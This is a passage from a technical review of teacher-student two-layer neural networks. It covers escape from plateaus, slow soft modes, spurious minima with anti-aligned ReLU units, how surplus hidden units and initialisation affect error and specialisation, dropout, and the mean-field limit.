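| Time to halve the loss, same $\eta$ | $4.0/\eta$ | $7.9/\eta$ |
| Time to halve the loss, $\eta=cK$ | $1.35/c$ | $1.32/c$ |

At the same learning rate, doubling the width nearly doubles the escape time. Bocchi and colleagues solved the overlap equations for $M=3$ at many values of $\eta$ and found, for each width, the learning rate that halved the loss with the fewest examples. This best rate grew in proportion to $K$. When it is used, $K$ drops out of the exponent and remains only in the prefactor, so a student with six units escapes about 2 percent sooner than one with three. Even an infinitely wide student would escape only 6 or 7 percent sooner by the same formula.

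The geometry of the plateau fits this result. For 10,000 inputs, doubling the student's hidden units from three to six changes the ratio of downhill to flat directions by less than 0.02 percent.

This second result is about escape, not specialisation in the strict sense. Rotating the student's weight vectors into one another leaves a quadratic network's output unchanged, so the student can recover the space that the teacher vectors span without matching any individual teacher unit. Still, in both erf and quadratic networks, extra units delay the escape if the learning rate stays the same and make little difference if the learning rate grows with the width.

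### A slow mode after specialisation

Extra units slow learning more clearly at the end of training. With $K=M$ and noiseless labels, the loss of an erf student falls exponentially once the units have specialised. With $K>M$, Richert and colleagues found that the loss falls as a power law instead, $L\propto t^{-2}$.

They analysed the case of two teacher units and four student units, in which two student units settle on each teacher unit. Suppose that the two units of one pair differ from the correct vector by $+\delta$ and $-\delta$, which changes their weighted sums by $+\epsilon$ and $-\epsilon$. Their joint output is

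$$g(a+\epsilon)+g(a-\epsilon)\approx 2g(a)+g''(a)\,\epsilon^2 .$$

The first-order changes cancel, so the output error is of order $\delta^2$, the loss of order $\delta^4$ and the gradient of order $\delta^3$. Solutions of $d\delta/dt=-c\,\delta^3$ decay as $t^{-1/2}$, so the loss decays as $t^{-2}$.

Richert and colleagues call such a direction, in which the loss hardly rises, a *soft mode*. They linearised the overlap equations around the perfect solution and found four decay rates: $0.11\,\eta$, $0.011\,\eta$ and two equal to zero. Both zero rates belong to differences within a pair.

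For ReLU units the exponent differs because the activation function has a kink. The outputs of the two displaced units sum to the correct value except on inputs near the boundary where the units switch on. These inputs have probability of order $\delta$, and the error on them is of order $\delta$. The loss is therefore of order $\delta^3$ and the gradient of order $\delta^2$, so $\delta$ decays as $1/t$ and the loss as $t^{-3}$.

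Xu and Du (2023), in *Over-Parameterization Exponentially Slows Down Gradient Descent for Learning a Single Neuron*, proved this rate for a teacher with one ReLU unit. A student with one unit converges exponentially. For any student with two or more units, they showed that the loss under gradient descent from small random weights falls to zero at least as fast as $t^{-3}$, and that gradient flow from such a start is, with high probability, no faster. To prove the lower bound, they summed the distances between student units, measured perpendicular to the teacher vector, and showed that this sum cannot shrink faster than $1/t$. The bound needs a random start because some special starts avoid the slowdown. For example, if all student units start out identical, there are no distances between them to shrink, and they converge as quickly as a single unit.

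"Exponentially" in the title describes the mathematical form of the slowdown. How much the slowdown matters in practice depends on the accuracy required. Under exponential convergence, each further thousandfold reduction of the loss takes the same additional time. Under a $t^{-3}$ law, each such reduction multiplies the total training time by ten, and under a $t^{-2}$ law by about 32. Zhu, Liu and Cevher proved a $T^{-3}$ rate for larger teachers, so the ReLU result is not limited to a single teacher unit.

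*The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape* (Safran, Yehudai and Shamir, 2020) describes the geometry behind the slow mode for ReLU units and perpendicular teacher vectors. With $K=M$, the perfect solutions are isolated points, where the curvature of the loss is at least $\frac14-\frac1{2\pi}\approx0.09$ in every direction. With $K>M$, several student units can share one teacher vector in any proportion, so the perfect solutions form continuous sets. Arbitrarily close to every perfect solution that contains no zero vector, there are points where the loss curves downwards in some direction. Safran and colleagues also showed that the loss still rises like a bowl in most directions away from a perfect solution, up to a small error term in their bound. The exceptions are displacements that cancel within each group of units sharing a teacher vector, which include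 the slow differences between paired units.

### Splitting one unit into several

Extra units matter much more when a student gets stuck at a spurious minimum than when it converges slowly to zero loss. We can see how they change the landscape by taking a narrow student at a stationary point and replacing one hidden unit with two copies. If the unit has first-layer weights $w$ and second-layer weights $v$, both copies keep $w$, and their second-layer weights are $\lambda v$ and $(1-\lambda)v$ for some number $\lambda$.

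The wider network computes the same function for every $\lambda$. Its gradient is still zero, because the derivative with respect to each copy's second-layer weight is the same as for the original unit, and the derivative with respect to each copy's vector is the original one times $\lambda$ or $1-\lambda$. One stationary point therefore becomes a line of them. With three copies it becomes a plane, and each further copy adds a dimension. Kenji Fukumizu and Shun-ichi Amari analysed this construction in 2000. Şimşek and colleagues later applied the idea to perfect solutions and showed that a single extra unit connects all the permuted solutions into one set.

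Whether the points on such a line are minima or saddles depends on the unit that was split. Ding, Li and Sun (2026), in *A Geometric Characterization of the Stationary Plateau for Two-Layer Neural Networks*, give a nearly complete classification for smooth activation functions and trainable second-layer weights. It rests on a matrix that they call the *inner Hessian* of the unit:

$$H=v\sum_{x}\big(f(x)-f^*(x)\big)\,g''(w\cdot x)\,x\,x^{\top},$$

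where the sum runs over the training examples. This is the part of the loss's curvature that comes from the remaining error, and it vanishes when the fit is perfect.

A short calculation shows how $H$ enters. Move the first copy's vector by $(1-\lambda)u$ and the second copy's by $-\lambda u$. To first order the changes in the output cancel, and the loss changes by

$$\tfrac12\,\lambda(1-\lambda)\,u^{\top}Hu .$$

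The factor $\lambda(1-\lambda)$ is positive between 0 and 1 and negative outside. If the narrow student was at a minimum with positive loss, the points on the line are therefore of these types:

| Eigenvalues of $H$ | $0<\lambda<1$ | $\lambda<0$ or $\lambda>1$ |
|---|---|---|
| All positive | minima | saddles |
| All negative | saddles | minima |
| Some of each sign | saddles | saddles |

The points $\lambda=0$ and $\lambda=1$ are saddles in all three cases. With more than two copies, the resulting points are minima for positive eigenvalues if all the coefficients are positive, and for negative eigenvalues if exactly one coefficient is positive and the rest are negative. If a nonzero $H$ has some zero eigenvalues, Ding and colleagues show that there is still a region of saddles. Splitting a unit at a saddle produces only saddles, because the wider network can reproduce any parameter change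 that lowers the narrow network's loss.

The symmetric saddle is an example of this construction. A student with $K$ tied units is a one-unit student whose unit has split into $K$ equal parts, so each coefficient is $1/K$. A one-unit student cannot improve on the average feature. With several units, displacements that favour one teacher unit over another can cancel in the sum and still lower the loss, because the inner Hessian is negative in those directions.

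Extra units do not remove every trap this way. In the first row of the table, a segment of the line still consists of minima. The classification covers only points that come from splitting, and a wider network can also have minima with no counterpart in a narrower one.

### What a trapped ReLU student looks like

Safran and Shamir found their spurious minima for 6 to 20 perpendicular ReLU teacher units by running gradient descent until it stopped at a positive loss. They then used exact arithmetic to verify that the gradient there was tiny and the curvature positive in every direction, which guarantees a local minimum nearby.

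The smallest example has six units on each side. In the basis of the teacher vectors, with the weights scaled to absorb the factor $1/\sqrt d$, the student's vectors have these components:

| Component along | The misplaced unit | Each of the other five units |
|---|---|---|
| the teacher vector without a match | −0.60 | 0.31 |
| the unit's own teacher vector | – | 0.99 |
| each remaining teacher vector | 0.22 | −0.05 |

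In this trap, five of the student's six units have specialised almost correctly, but the sixth is *anti-aligned*, pointing away from the teacher vector it should match. The loss is 0.025, whereas six tied units on the average feature would have a loss of 1.17. The trap has a much lower loss than the symmetric plateau, and a student reaches it only after most of its units have separated.

Let $z$ be the weighted sum of the unmatched teacher unit. The other student units can compensate for an anti-aligned unit because $\mathrm{ReLU}(-z)=\mathrm{ReLU}(z)-z$, so a unit pointing in exactly the opposite direction to the teacher produces the correct output minus a linear function. If each of the other $M-1$ student units adds a small multiple $\epsilon$ of the unmatched teacher vector to its own weight vector, it contributes $\epsilon z$ on the half of the inputs where it is active, or $\epsilon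 z/2$ on average. These contributions add up to the missing $z$ when $\epsilon$ is about $2/M$.

The remaining difference is between contributing $\epsilon z$ half the time and $\epsilon z/2$ all the time. For wide networks, this produces a loss of about $0.5/M$. The anti-aligned unit can reduce this to about $0.30/M$ by adding small components along the other teacher vectors.

Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli (2026), in *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape*, attribute the trap's stability to this compensation. Once the other units supply the missing linear function, reversing the anti-aligned unit would add that function a second time and raise the loss.

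The table of components also shows a striking regularity. The five specialised units are interchangeable: permuting them together with their teacher vectors leaves the whole configuration unchanged. Arjevani and Field, in *Analytic Study of Families of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, observed that spurious minima generally keep a large part of the symmetry of the perfect solution. A handful of numbers then describes a minimum at any width, and they could expand its loss in powers of $1/\sqrt M$. With one anti-aligned unit the leading term is

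$$\Big(\frac12-\frac{2}{\pi^2}\Big)\frac1M\approx\frac{0.30}{M},$$

and it is twice as large with two such units and three times as large with three. The leading term is only a rough guide for narrow networks. At $M=6$ it gives 0.050, twice the true value.

Arjevani and Field also found minima in which almost all units are anti-aligned. The loss at these minima tends to $\frac12-\frac1\pi\approx0.18$ instead of zero as the width grows, but runs from the usual random starts seem to end more often at the minima with lower loss. The curvature at the spurious minima differs from the curvature at the perfect solution only by terms of order $1/\sqrt M$. The flatness of a minimum is therefore a poor guide to whether it is a trap in wide networks.

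### Why two units have no such trap

With two student units and two perpendicular teacher units there are no spurious minima, a result that Xu and Du credit to Wu, Luo and Lee's 2018 work. This is consistent with the minima at six units, because compensation needs many units. Each of the five specialised units at $M=6$ turns only slightly away from its own teacher vector, but with $M=2$ a single unit would have to supply the whole missing linear function. The estimate for $\epsilon$ is then 2, so the unit would have to point mostly towards the other teacher vector rather than its own.

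Arjevani and Field treated the width as a continuous number and found that the configuration with one anti-aligned unit changes from a saddle to a minimum at a width of about 5.71. Six is therefore the smallest whole-number width at which it can trap a student. In Safran and Shamir's experiments, gradient descent always seemed to reach zero loss when both networks had fewer than six units.

The threshold applies to perpendicular teacher vectors. The spurious minimum that Zimmermann and colleagues constructed for three teacher units in a plane shows that other arrangements can create traps at smaller widths.

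### One or two extra units

Traps become common soon after they appear. Safran and Shamir ran gradient descent from 1,000 random starts for each pair of widths up to 20. These are the shares of runs that ended at a verified spurious minimum:

| Teacher units $M$ | $K=M$ | $K=M+1$ | $K=M+2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.3% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 34.6% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 14 | 73.6% | 5.5% | 0% |
| 17 | 89.7% | 20.9% | 0% |

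Splitting a unit in two explains much of this effect. For ReLU units, the inner Hessian averages the error over inputs at the boundary where the unit switches on. If the student's output is too low there, the two halves can lower the loss by tilting in opposite directions, as two tied units do at the symmetric saddle.

Safran and colleagues proved that if the lengths of the student vectors sum to at most $M$, then at any spurious minimum with $K\le M$, at least one unit has an inner Hessian with a negative eigenvalue. Splitting this unit into two parallel parts, in any proportion, turns the minimum into a saddle. They then checked the length condition on the minima that gradient descent found for widths from 6 to 100, with 600 runs at each width. Every minimum met the condition, and the inner Hessian of every unit had a negative eigenvalue, so splitting any one unit would have turned the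 minimum into a saddle.

This argument does not explain why some students with one extra unit still fail. Huang and colleagues investigated these failures by solving the overlap equations for gradient flow from 10,000 random starts, with a perpendicular teacher of 17 units. The final losses clustered at separate levels, and each level corresponded to a number of anti-aligned student units:

| Anti-aligned units at the end | $K=17$ | $K=18$ | $K=19$ |
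|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (zero loss) | 13.09% | 59.29% | 99.63% |
| 1 | 27.52% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| 2 | 29.05% | 2.10% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 18.94% | 10.83% | 0.31% |
| 4 | 7.55% | 8.99% | 0% |

A student as wide as its teacher needs between seven and eight attempts on average to reach zero loss, while a student with two extra units (12 percent more weights) almost always succeeds on the first attempt. The paper describes nearly all runs with one extra unit as successful, but its own table shows a success rate of only 59 percent.

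A second table in the paper, comparing training methods, lists only 77.50 percent for plain gradient descent with two extra units. Huang and colleagues do not explain why this differs from 99.63 percent. The higher figure is more plausible, because Safran and Shamir found no trap in 1,000 runs at the same widths and training both layers gave 99.48 percent in the second table.

The two studies agree less well for one extra unit. Safran and Shamir counted 21 percent of runs as trapped, while Huang and colleagues counted 37 percent as trapped and another 6 percent as not settled. The first extra unit has a large benefit in both studies, but the exact size is uncertain.

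One extra unit removes the simplest trap. Huang and colleagues found no stable solution with a single anti-aligned unit at $K=18$, and none of their runs ended in one. When they slightly disturbed the weights of a trapped student, it returned to the trap, but it escaped if they had first added an inactive unit.

Traps with two or more anti-aligned units remain when hidden units are added, and they are not traps from a narrower network with an idle unit added. In an example by Safran and Shamir with eight teacher units and nine student units, seven student units nearly match a teacher vector each, while the other two both point away from the eighth. These two are not parallel, so they cannot have come from splitting one unit. Results about splitting therefore cannot rule out such a minimum.

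Two extra units may not be enough for much wider teachers. In Safran and Shamir's experiments with one extra unit, the share of trapped runs rose from 0.1 percent at $M=10$ to 49 percent at $M=19$. With two extra units, a few of Huang and colleagues' runs already failed at $M=17$. Convergence theorems for infinitely wide networks do not establish how many extra units a given teacher requires.

The traps do not require the idealised set-up of the overlap equations. With randomly drawn teacher vectors and 196, 392 or 784 inputs, Huang and colleagues found the same loss levels, though they were more blurred with fewer inputs. The benefit of extra units depends on whether their vectors can shrink. When Huang and colleagues fixed the length of every student vector, a student with 19 units could not reach zero loss on a 17-unit teacher, because the two spare units' vectors could not shrink to zero.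 The lowest loss was about 0.355.

Anti-alignment also seems to depend on the activation function. When the student and teacher each had 12 hidden units and vectors of fixed length, anti-aligned units appeared with a leaky ReLU, which has a small slope for negative inputs, but not in a few runs with erf units. The erf runs still ended in local minima, so erf students can also get trapped by a different mechanism.

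## What the extra units learn and how it changes test error

With exact labels, surplus hidden units slow training, but the student can still reach zero loss. With noisy labels $f^*(x)+\sigma\zeta$, where $\zeta$ is drawn anew from a standard Gaussian for each example, online SGD at a fixed learning rate leaves some error relative to the noiseless teacher. This final error depends on what the $K-M$ surplus units do.

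### Surplus units without a teacher unit

In a soft committee machine with erf units, the surplus units have nothing useful to learn. Each second-layer weight is 1, so two units aligned with the same teacher unit would produce twice its output. Goldt and colleagues examined the final overlaps of students that had 784 inputs and a two-unit teacher. With three student units, two matched the teacher's units and the weights of the third shrank almost to zero. With five, some surplus units pointed in exactly opposite directions, so their outputs cancelled because erf is odd.

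A surplus unit therefore behaves like a unit whose teacher has zero weights, but it still receives noise. To see how much, take a student that matches the teacher, and let $q$ be the mean squared displacement of one unit's weights from their correct values. The noise increases $q$ and the gradient reduces it:

$$\frac{dq}{dt}=\eta^2\sigma^2v^2G-2\eta v^2G\,q,\qquad G=\mathbb E[g'(a)^2],$$

where $v$ is the unit's second-layer weight and $a$ its weighted sum. The two terms balance at $q=\eta\sigma^2/2$, whatever the activation function and the value of $v$. The displacement changes the output by an amount with variance $v^2Gq$, and half of this variance is the unit's contribution to the error.

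The units also affect one another. They all receive the same noise, which makes their displacements add up, but each unit also corrects the errors of the others. In the total these two effects cancel, so for small $\eta$ and $\sigma$ the final error is

$$\epsilon=\frac{\eta\sigma^2}{4}\sum_{k=1}^{K}v_k^2\,\mathbb E[g'(a_k)^2].$$

For erf units, $G$ is $2/\pi$ if the weights are zero and $2/(\pi\sqrt3)$ if the weight vector is as long as a teacher vector with $T_{mm}=1$. A soft committee machine then has the final error

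$$\epsilon=\frac{\eta\sigma^2}{2\pi}\Big(K-M+\frac{M}{\sqrt3}\Big).$$

Goldt and colleagues derived this formula by expanding the overlap equations around the perfect solution. A surplus unit adds $\sqrt3$ times as much error as a specialised one because its weighted sum stays in the steepest part of the erf curve, where a given change in the weights has the largest effect on the output.

For a two-unit teacher with $\eta=0.05$ and $\sigma=0.01$, the formula gives:

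| Student units | Surplus units | Bracket in the formula | Final error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1.15 | $9.2\times10^{-7}$ |
| 5 | 3 | 4.15 | $3.3\times10^{-6}$ |

Three extra units multiply the error by 3.6. Single training runs with 784 inputs agreed closely with the full theory, which includes higher-order terms in $\eta$.

Even if the learning rate falls with the width as $\eta=1/K$, the error of erf students rises with $K$ and then levels off at a value that does not depend on $M$.

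Goldt and colleagues checked whether the harm from surplus units depends on details of the set-up:

- Weight decay, which shrinks all weights a little at each step, did not improve any student with surplus units.
- Averaging each step over a mini-batch of examples lowered the error, with little further gain beyond about 100 examples. The best student still had as many units as the teacher.
- Replacing the Gaussian inputs with MNIST images, while a random teacher still supplied the labels, gave the same dependence on width within the experimental error.

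The MNIST check covers only the input distribution, since the task was still to imitate a small teacher, not to recognise digits. All three checks used plenty of data, but students wider than their teachers can do better when training sets are small.

### Several units for one teacher unit

The effect of width reverses for erf students when the second layer learns too. Goldt and colleagues trained students of several widths on a two-unit teacher whose second-layer weights were both 4, and the wider students ended with lower errors.

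In the student with five units, two units aligned with the first teacher unit, with overlaps of about 0.85, and the other three aligned with the second, so none was idle. Within each group, the second-layer weights added up to about 4. Goldt and colleagues call this the *denoising solution* and describe the output as a weighted average of several estimates of each teacher unit.

For a teacher with one unit and second-layer weight $v^*$, they found a final error at small learning rates of

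$$\epsilon=\frac{\eta\sigma^2(v^*)^2}{2\sqrt3\,\pi K}.$$

The general formula for $\epsilon$ gives the same result if all $K$ units copy the teacher's vector and have second-layer weights $v^*/K$. The sum of $v_k^2$ is then $(v^*)^2/K$. With $v^*=1$, the two ways of training compare as follows, in units of $\eta\sigma^2/(2\pi)$:

| Student units | Only the first layer learns | Both layers learn |
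|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 1.58 | 0.29 |
| 5 | 4.58 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 9.58 | 0.06 |

Averaging the units that share a teacher unit reduces noise only if their errors differ. These units train on the same examples with the same label noise, so if their weights are equal, their errors are equal too. In the calculation by Goldt and colleagues, all units in such a group have identical weight vectors, so averaging them removes no noise.

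The error falls because each unit's smaller second-layer weight makes its steps smaller. A group of $K$ copies behaves like a single unit with a learning rate of $\eta/K$, so it also corrects its remaining errors $K$ times more slowly. If $\eta$ grows in proportion to $K$, the wider student loses its advantage.

Large students also have difficulty reaching the denoising solution because they can spend a long time on a plateau where their units are unevenly divided among the teacher's units. With ten student units and two teacher units, the general formula gives an error only 4 percent higher for a six-to-four division than for an even one, and 19 percent higher for seven to three. Because these differences are small, the gradient that would move a unit from one group to the other is weak.

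### ReLU and linear students

ReLU students did not show the one-to-one pattern in these experiments. When only the first layer learned, each of the five student units kept some overlap with the teacher's units, and none shut down. Goldt and colleagues also tested whether several ReLU units could specialise on one teacher unit and reduce the noise together, and found that this configuration was unstable.

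With all second-layer weights equal to 1, however, the kinks of different ReLU units cannot cancel, so a student that reproduces a ReLU teacher exactly must have every nonzero weight vector parallel to some teacher vector. The student with mixed overlaps was close to a perfect solution but not at one. Slow convergence or label noise may explain some of the mixing.

The final error of ReLU students still grew linearly with the number of surplus units, as the general formula predicts. For a ReLU, $G$ is $1/2$, so $K$ units give $\eta\sigma^2K/8$. Linear students, whose activation function is $g(z)=z$, have an error of

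$$\epsilon=\frac{\eta\sigma^2K}{4-2\eta K}.$$

A linear student with any number of units computes a single weighted sum of the inputs, so one unit can compute anything that more units can. Using $K$ units instead of one only raises the effective learning rate from $\eta$ to $\eta K$, and the error diverges as $\eta K$ approaches 2. Extra units can therefore raise the error even when they cannot specialise.

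When both layers learned from small random weights, the error of ReLU and linear students stayed constant as $K$ increased. (Goldt and colleagues write in their introduction that it changes, but their results section and plots show no change.) They suggest that the lack of specialisation may explain the difference from erf students.

The scale of the weights offers another explanation. A ReLU or linear unit computes the same function if its first-layer weights double and its second-layer weight halves. For such units, gradient flow conserves the *imbalance* $v_k^2-|w_k|^2/d$ when both layers have the same learning rate. If all weights start near zero, $v_k^2$ stays close to $|w_k|^2/d$, so a unit's strength, $v_k|w_k|/\sqrt d$, is close to $v_k^2$. The strengths of the student units that share a teacher unit must add up to the teacher unit's strength. The sum of $v_k^2$ is therefore the same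 for any number of student units, and so is the error. This argument would hold even if ReLU units did specialise.

Erf units can't be rescaled this way, because the length of a unit's weight vector determines the shape of its response. Each copy therefore needs the full length of the teacher vector, and only the second-layer weights can be divided among the copies.

### Why width can help or harm

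The sum of squared second-layer weights thus explains all of these results, including one for *normalised* students, whose second-layer weights stay fixed at $1/K$:

| Student | Second-layer weights at the end | Sum of $v_k^2$ | Error as $K$ grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the first layer learns | all equal to 1 | $K$ | rises |
| Erf, both layers learn | add up to $v^*$ for each teacher unit | falls as $1/K$ if shared equally | falls |
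| ReLU or linear, both layers learn from a small start | squares add up to a fixed total | constant | constant |
| Linear, normalised | all equal to $1/K$ | $1/K$ | falls |

Goldt and colleagues found that normalised students did better than students that learned both layers. The final weights of a normalised student are also a stationary point of two-layer training, but training from small random weights did not reach it. This is because training conserves the imbalance between the layers, and a normalised student's second-layer weights are too small for a network that started near zero in both layers.

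Adding hidden units does not by itself protect a student trained by online SGD from fitting noise. Several erf units can specialise in the same teacher unit, which lowers the error at a fixed learning rate. This benefit comes from smaller effective steps rather than from the number of units. Whether units share a teacher unit depends on which layers are trained.

### Dropout and independent errors

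Averaging would remove noise if the units were trained on different examples. *Dropout* does this to some extent by switching off a random selection of hidden units at each step. *Analytic theory of dropout regularization* (Mori and Mignacco, 2025) adds dropout to the overlap equations. In this model, each unit is active with probability $r$ during training. At test time, all units are active and the output is multiplied by $r$.

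The main dropout example has two student units, one teacher unit and fixed second-layer weights. Each student vector consists of a part along the teacher vector and a perpendicular part that is pure noise. Without dropout, the noise parts of the two units became strongly correlated. With dropout at $r=0.68$, the correlation was much weaker and the test error lower, although each unit was less well aligned with the teacher because it received fewer updates. The comparison covers only the first five examples per input component, so it does not measure the final error. The weaker correlation may not be the only cause of the improvement, since the factor $r$ also reduces the excess output that results when two student units fit one teacher unit.

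For early training from very small weights, Mori and Mignacco derived the activation probability that minimises the error. With $\eta=1$ and one teacher unit, their formula gives these values:

| Student units | Label noise $\sigma$ | Best activation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.91 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.34 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.53 |

More dropout works better when there is more noise or when the student has more units. But dropout can prevent specialisation. For $K=M$ and a small learning rate, Mori and Mignacco found a critical value of $r$ below which the symmetric state becomes stable, so the student never leaves the plateau.

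### How initial weights decide between sharing and specialising

When the second layer learns, one student unit can reproduce a teacher unit alone or several can share it. *A Theory of Initialisation's Impact on Specialisation* (Jarvis, Lee and colleagues, 2025) studies how the initial weights affect which happens. The paper uses "specialisation" slightly differently from the rest of this literature. In its definition, a student has specialised if one unit accounts for a feature and the others stay inactive, so a student whose units share a teacher unit has not specialised, even if all of them align with it.

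Their first model is a linear network with two hidden units and one output. Let $\omega_i$ be the product of unit $i$'s second-layer weight and the length of its first-layer vector, and $\lambda_i$ its imbalance. Once both units point in the right direction, and with time in suitable units,

$$\frac{d\omega_i}{dt}=\sqrt{\lambda_i^2+4\omega_i^2}\,\big(s-\omega_1-\omega_2\big),$$

where $s$ is the strength of the target. Both units respond to the same remaining error, and the one with the larger imbalance grows faster. As it grows it reduces the error, and the other unit slows down.

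Jarvis and colleagues counted a network as specialised if the faster unit finished learning before the slower one had begun. This happened when the faster unit's imbalance was large enough compared with the slower unit's, and they describe the change as a clear phase transition. Based on the equation, the change seems more gradual. If both units start with zero first-layer weights and positive imbalances, dividing one growth rate by the other and integrating gives $\omega_1/\omega_2=\lambda_1/\lambda_2$ at all times. Imbalances of 20 and 1 then lead to final shares of about 95 and 5 percent. Where the transition falls therefore depends on how small a unit's contribution must be for the unit to count as inactive.

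The second model is nonlinear, with one teacher unit, two student units and online SGD on both layers. Jarvis and colleagues set the initial second-layer weights to $r\cos\theta$ and $r\sin\theta$, where $r$ is now their overall size. At $\theta=0$ only one unit has a nonzero second-layer weight, and at $\theta=45$ degrees the two weights are equal. After training, they measured how evenly the two units contributed, using an entropy that is near 0 if only one unit contributes and about 0.7 if both contribute equally.

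The angle $\theta$ had the strongest effect, for both ReLU and erf students. Unequal output weights led to specialised solutions, and equal weights led to shared ones. Jarvis and colleagues write in their abstract that high entropy of the weights favours specialisation, but in their measurements it was favoured by unequal weights, which have low entropy. The sizes of the initial weights in the two layers also mattered. They also produced a ReLU student that specialised and an erf student that did not, and they conclude that initialisation matters more than the activation function.

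This shows that ReLU networks can specialise. It is consistent with the results for erf soft committee machines, where the fixed second-layer weights prevent several hidden units from jointly representing one teacher unit.

### Identical functions with different hidden units

In *Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks*, Wang (2026) proves a theorem that isolates the effect of scale. Several ReLU student units start in the same direction and contribute equal shares of the output. The teacher has one ReLU unit, whose direction is at most 60 degrees from theirs. If every student unit has the same imbalance, all of them learn the feature and keep equal shares. If one unit has a large imbalance $+D$ and the others have $-D$, that unit ends up producing the whole output and the contributions of the others fall to zero. The two cases have the same initial network function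 and the same final one.

This happens because a unit's first-layer vector turns faster when it is short and the output weight is large. For a single student unit, the time to align with the teacher is proportional to $1/D$ with positive imbalance and to $D$ with negative imbalance. The fast unit removes the error before the slow ones have turned noticeably. The slow units keep long first-layer vectors, but their output weights vanish. Wang proved this for noiseless gradient flow on the population loss and for gradient descent with small steps, provided $D$ is large enough for the number of units.

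### Consequences for later tasks

The distinction between shared and specialised units matters when a network learns a second task. Jarvis and colleagues trained a student on one teacher and then on a second, varying how similar the two teachers were and using separate output weights for each task. They measured forgetting as the increase in error on the first task.

When the student had learned the first task with a specialised solution, forgetting could be greatest at intermediate task similarity. For a very different second task, the student activated its spare unit and left the first one mostly intact, whereas at intermediate similarity it reused and altered the first unit. When the student's units had shared the first task, none was spare, and forgetting decreased as the tasks became more similar. If the initial output weights for the second task were large and unequal, the student reused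 its specialised unit at every similarity, and the peak disappeared. Experiments with sets of MNIST digits gave qualitatively similar curves of forgetting against task similarity.

*Elastic weight consolidation* is meant to reduce forgetting by penalising changes to weights that were important for the first task. At penalty strengths of $10^{-2}$ and $10^{-4}$, a specialised student learned the second task with low error on both tasks. With a shared solution, all units were equally important, so a strong penalty blocked learning of the second task and a weak one allowed forgetting of the first.

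Jarvis and colleagues also tested initial imbalance in autoencoders, networks that compress or re-encode their inputs and then reconstruct them. On images of simple three-dimensional shapes, smaller initial weights in the early encoder layers and larger ones in the encoder's last layer made individual internal variables correspond more closely to single properties of the image. The reconstruction error hardly changed. In a second test, larger output weights made an autoencoder's hidden units respond to fewer inputs, but only if training did not already penalise activity. These experiments were small, with four random seeds in the first and ten runs in the second.

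However, a specialised student can have higher test error than one whose units share a feature. Suppose eight student units in Wang's setting are trained on noisy labels, with online SGD updating both layers. If all eight share the feature with zero imbalance, each has a squared output weight of $1/8$, and these sum to 1. If one unit learns the feature alone with $D=32$, its squared output weight is about 32. At the same small learning rate, the general formula gives the specialised student about 32 times the error of the shared one.

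## The infinite-width limit, where training moves a distribution of units

The overlap equations become unwieldy for very wide students. Since the numbering of the units is arbitrary, it is easier to track what fraction of them lies in each region of weight space than to follow each one. A probability distribution over weights then describes the student, and training moves that distribution. Several groups worked out this description independently in 2018.

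### From units to a distribution

Let the student's output be an average over its units,

$$f(x)=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K\phi(x;\theta_k),\qquad \phi(x;\theta)=v\,g(w\cdot x),$$

where $\theta=(v,w)$ collects the weights of one unit and $w$ absorbs the factor $1/\sqrt d$. Multiplying out the square in the population loss gives

$$L=\tfrac12\mathbb E[f^{*2}]-\frac1K\sum_kF(\theta_k)+\frac1{2K^2}\sum_{j,k}U(\theta_j,\theta_k),$$

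with $F(\theta)=\mathbb E[f^*\phi(x;\theta)]$ and $U(\theta,\theta')=\mathbb E[\phi(x;\theta)\phi(x;\theta')]$. These are the pull of the teacher and the interaction between student units, as in the overlap equations. The factor $1/K$ makes the gradient of each unit small, so it is convenient to speed up time by a factor of $K$. Gradient flow then becomes

$$\frac{d\theta_k}{dt}=-\nabla\Psi(\theta_k),\qquad \Psi(\theta)=-F(\theta)+\frac1K\sum_jU(\theta,\theta_j)=\mathbb E\big[(f-f^*)\,\phi(x;\theta)\big].$$

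Every unit moves downhill in the same potential $\Psi$, and each unit contributes only a $1/K$ share to it. Its value at $\theta$ is the correlation between the student's current error and the output of a unit with weights $\theta$. Adding a unit where $\Psi$ is negative would reduce the loss.

Now let $\rho$ be the distribution that puts mass $1/K$ on each unit. The average of any smooth function $\chi$ over the units changes at the rate

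$$\frac{d}{dt}\int\chi\,d\rho=\frac1K\sum_k\nabla\chi(\theta_k)\cdot\frac{d\theta_k}{dt}=-\int\nabla\chi\cdot\nabla\Psi\,d\rho,$$

and integration by parts turns this into an equation for $\rho$ itself:

$$\partial_t\rho=\nabla\cdot(\rho\,\nabla\Psi).$$

This is a continuity equation, like the one for a fluid. Mass moves with velocity $-\nabla\Psi$ and is conserved. The equation is nonlinear because $\Psi$ depends on $\rho$ through the student's output.

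Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden (2018), in *Trainability and Accuracy of Neural Networks*, derive the equation this way, and the derivation also holds for finite $K$. Under gradient flow, the width matters only through the starting distribution, which consists of $K$ points instead of being smooth. Chizat and Bach (2018), in *On the Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Over-parameterized Models*, proved that the solutions for finite $K$ converge to the solution for the smooth distribution as $K$ grows. Mei, Montanari and Nguyen (2018), in *A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layer Neural Networks*, proved the same for online SGD with steps much smaller than $1/d$. Sirignano and Spiliopoulos (2018), in *Mean Field Analysis of Neural Networks*, also treated SGD and showed that the trained units become statistically independent in the limit.

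Since $K$ does not appear in the equation, the length of a plateau in this limit does not depend on the width. This agrees with the results for narrow networks, where extra units hardly changed the escape time if the learning rate grew in proportion to $K$. Scaling the learning rate this way is equivalent to speeding up time by a factor of $K$.

### Why the scaling of the output matters

Suppose the student divides the sum by $\sqrt K$ instead of $K$. If every unit's output changes by $\delta$ in the same direction, the student's output changes by $K\delta/\sqrt K=\sqrt K\,\delta$. A substantial change in the function therefore requires each unit's output to change by only about $1/\sqrt K$, or 1 percent for 10,000 units. With the factor $1/K$, it requires each unit's output to change by order one.

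The consequence for training is visible in the equation for the student's function:

$$\partial_tf(x)=-\mathbb E_{x'}\big[H_\rho(x,x')\,(f(x')-f^*(x'))\big],\qquad H_\rho(x,x')=\int\nabla_\theta\phi(x;\theta)\cdot\nabla_\theta\phi(x';\theta)\,d\rho(\theta).$$
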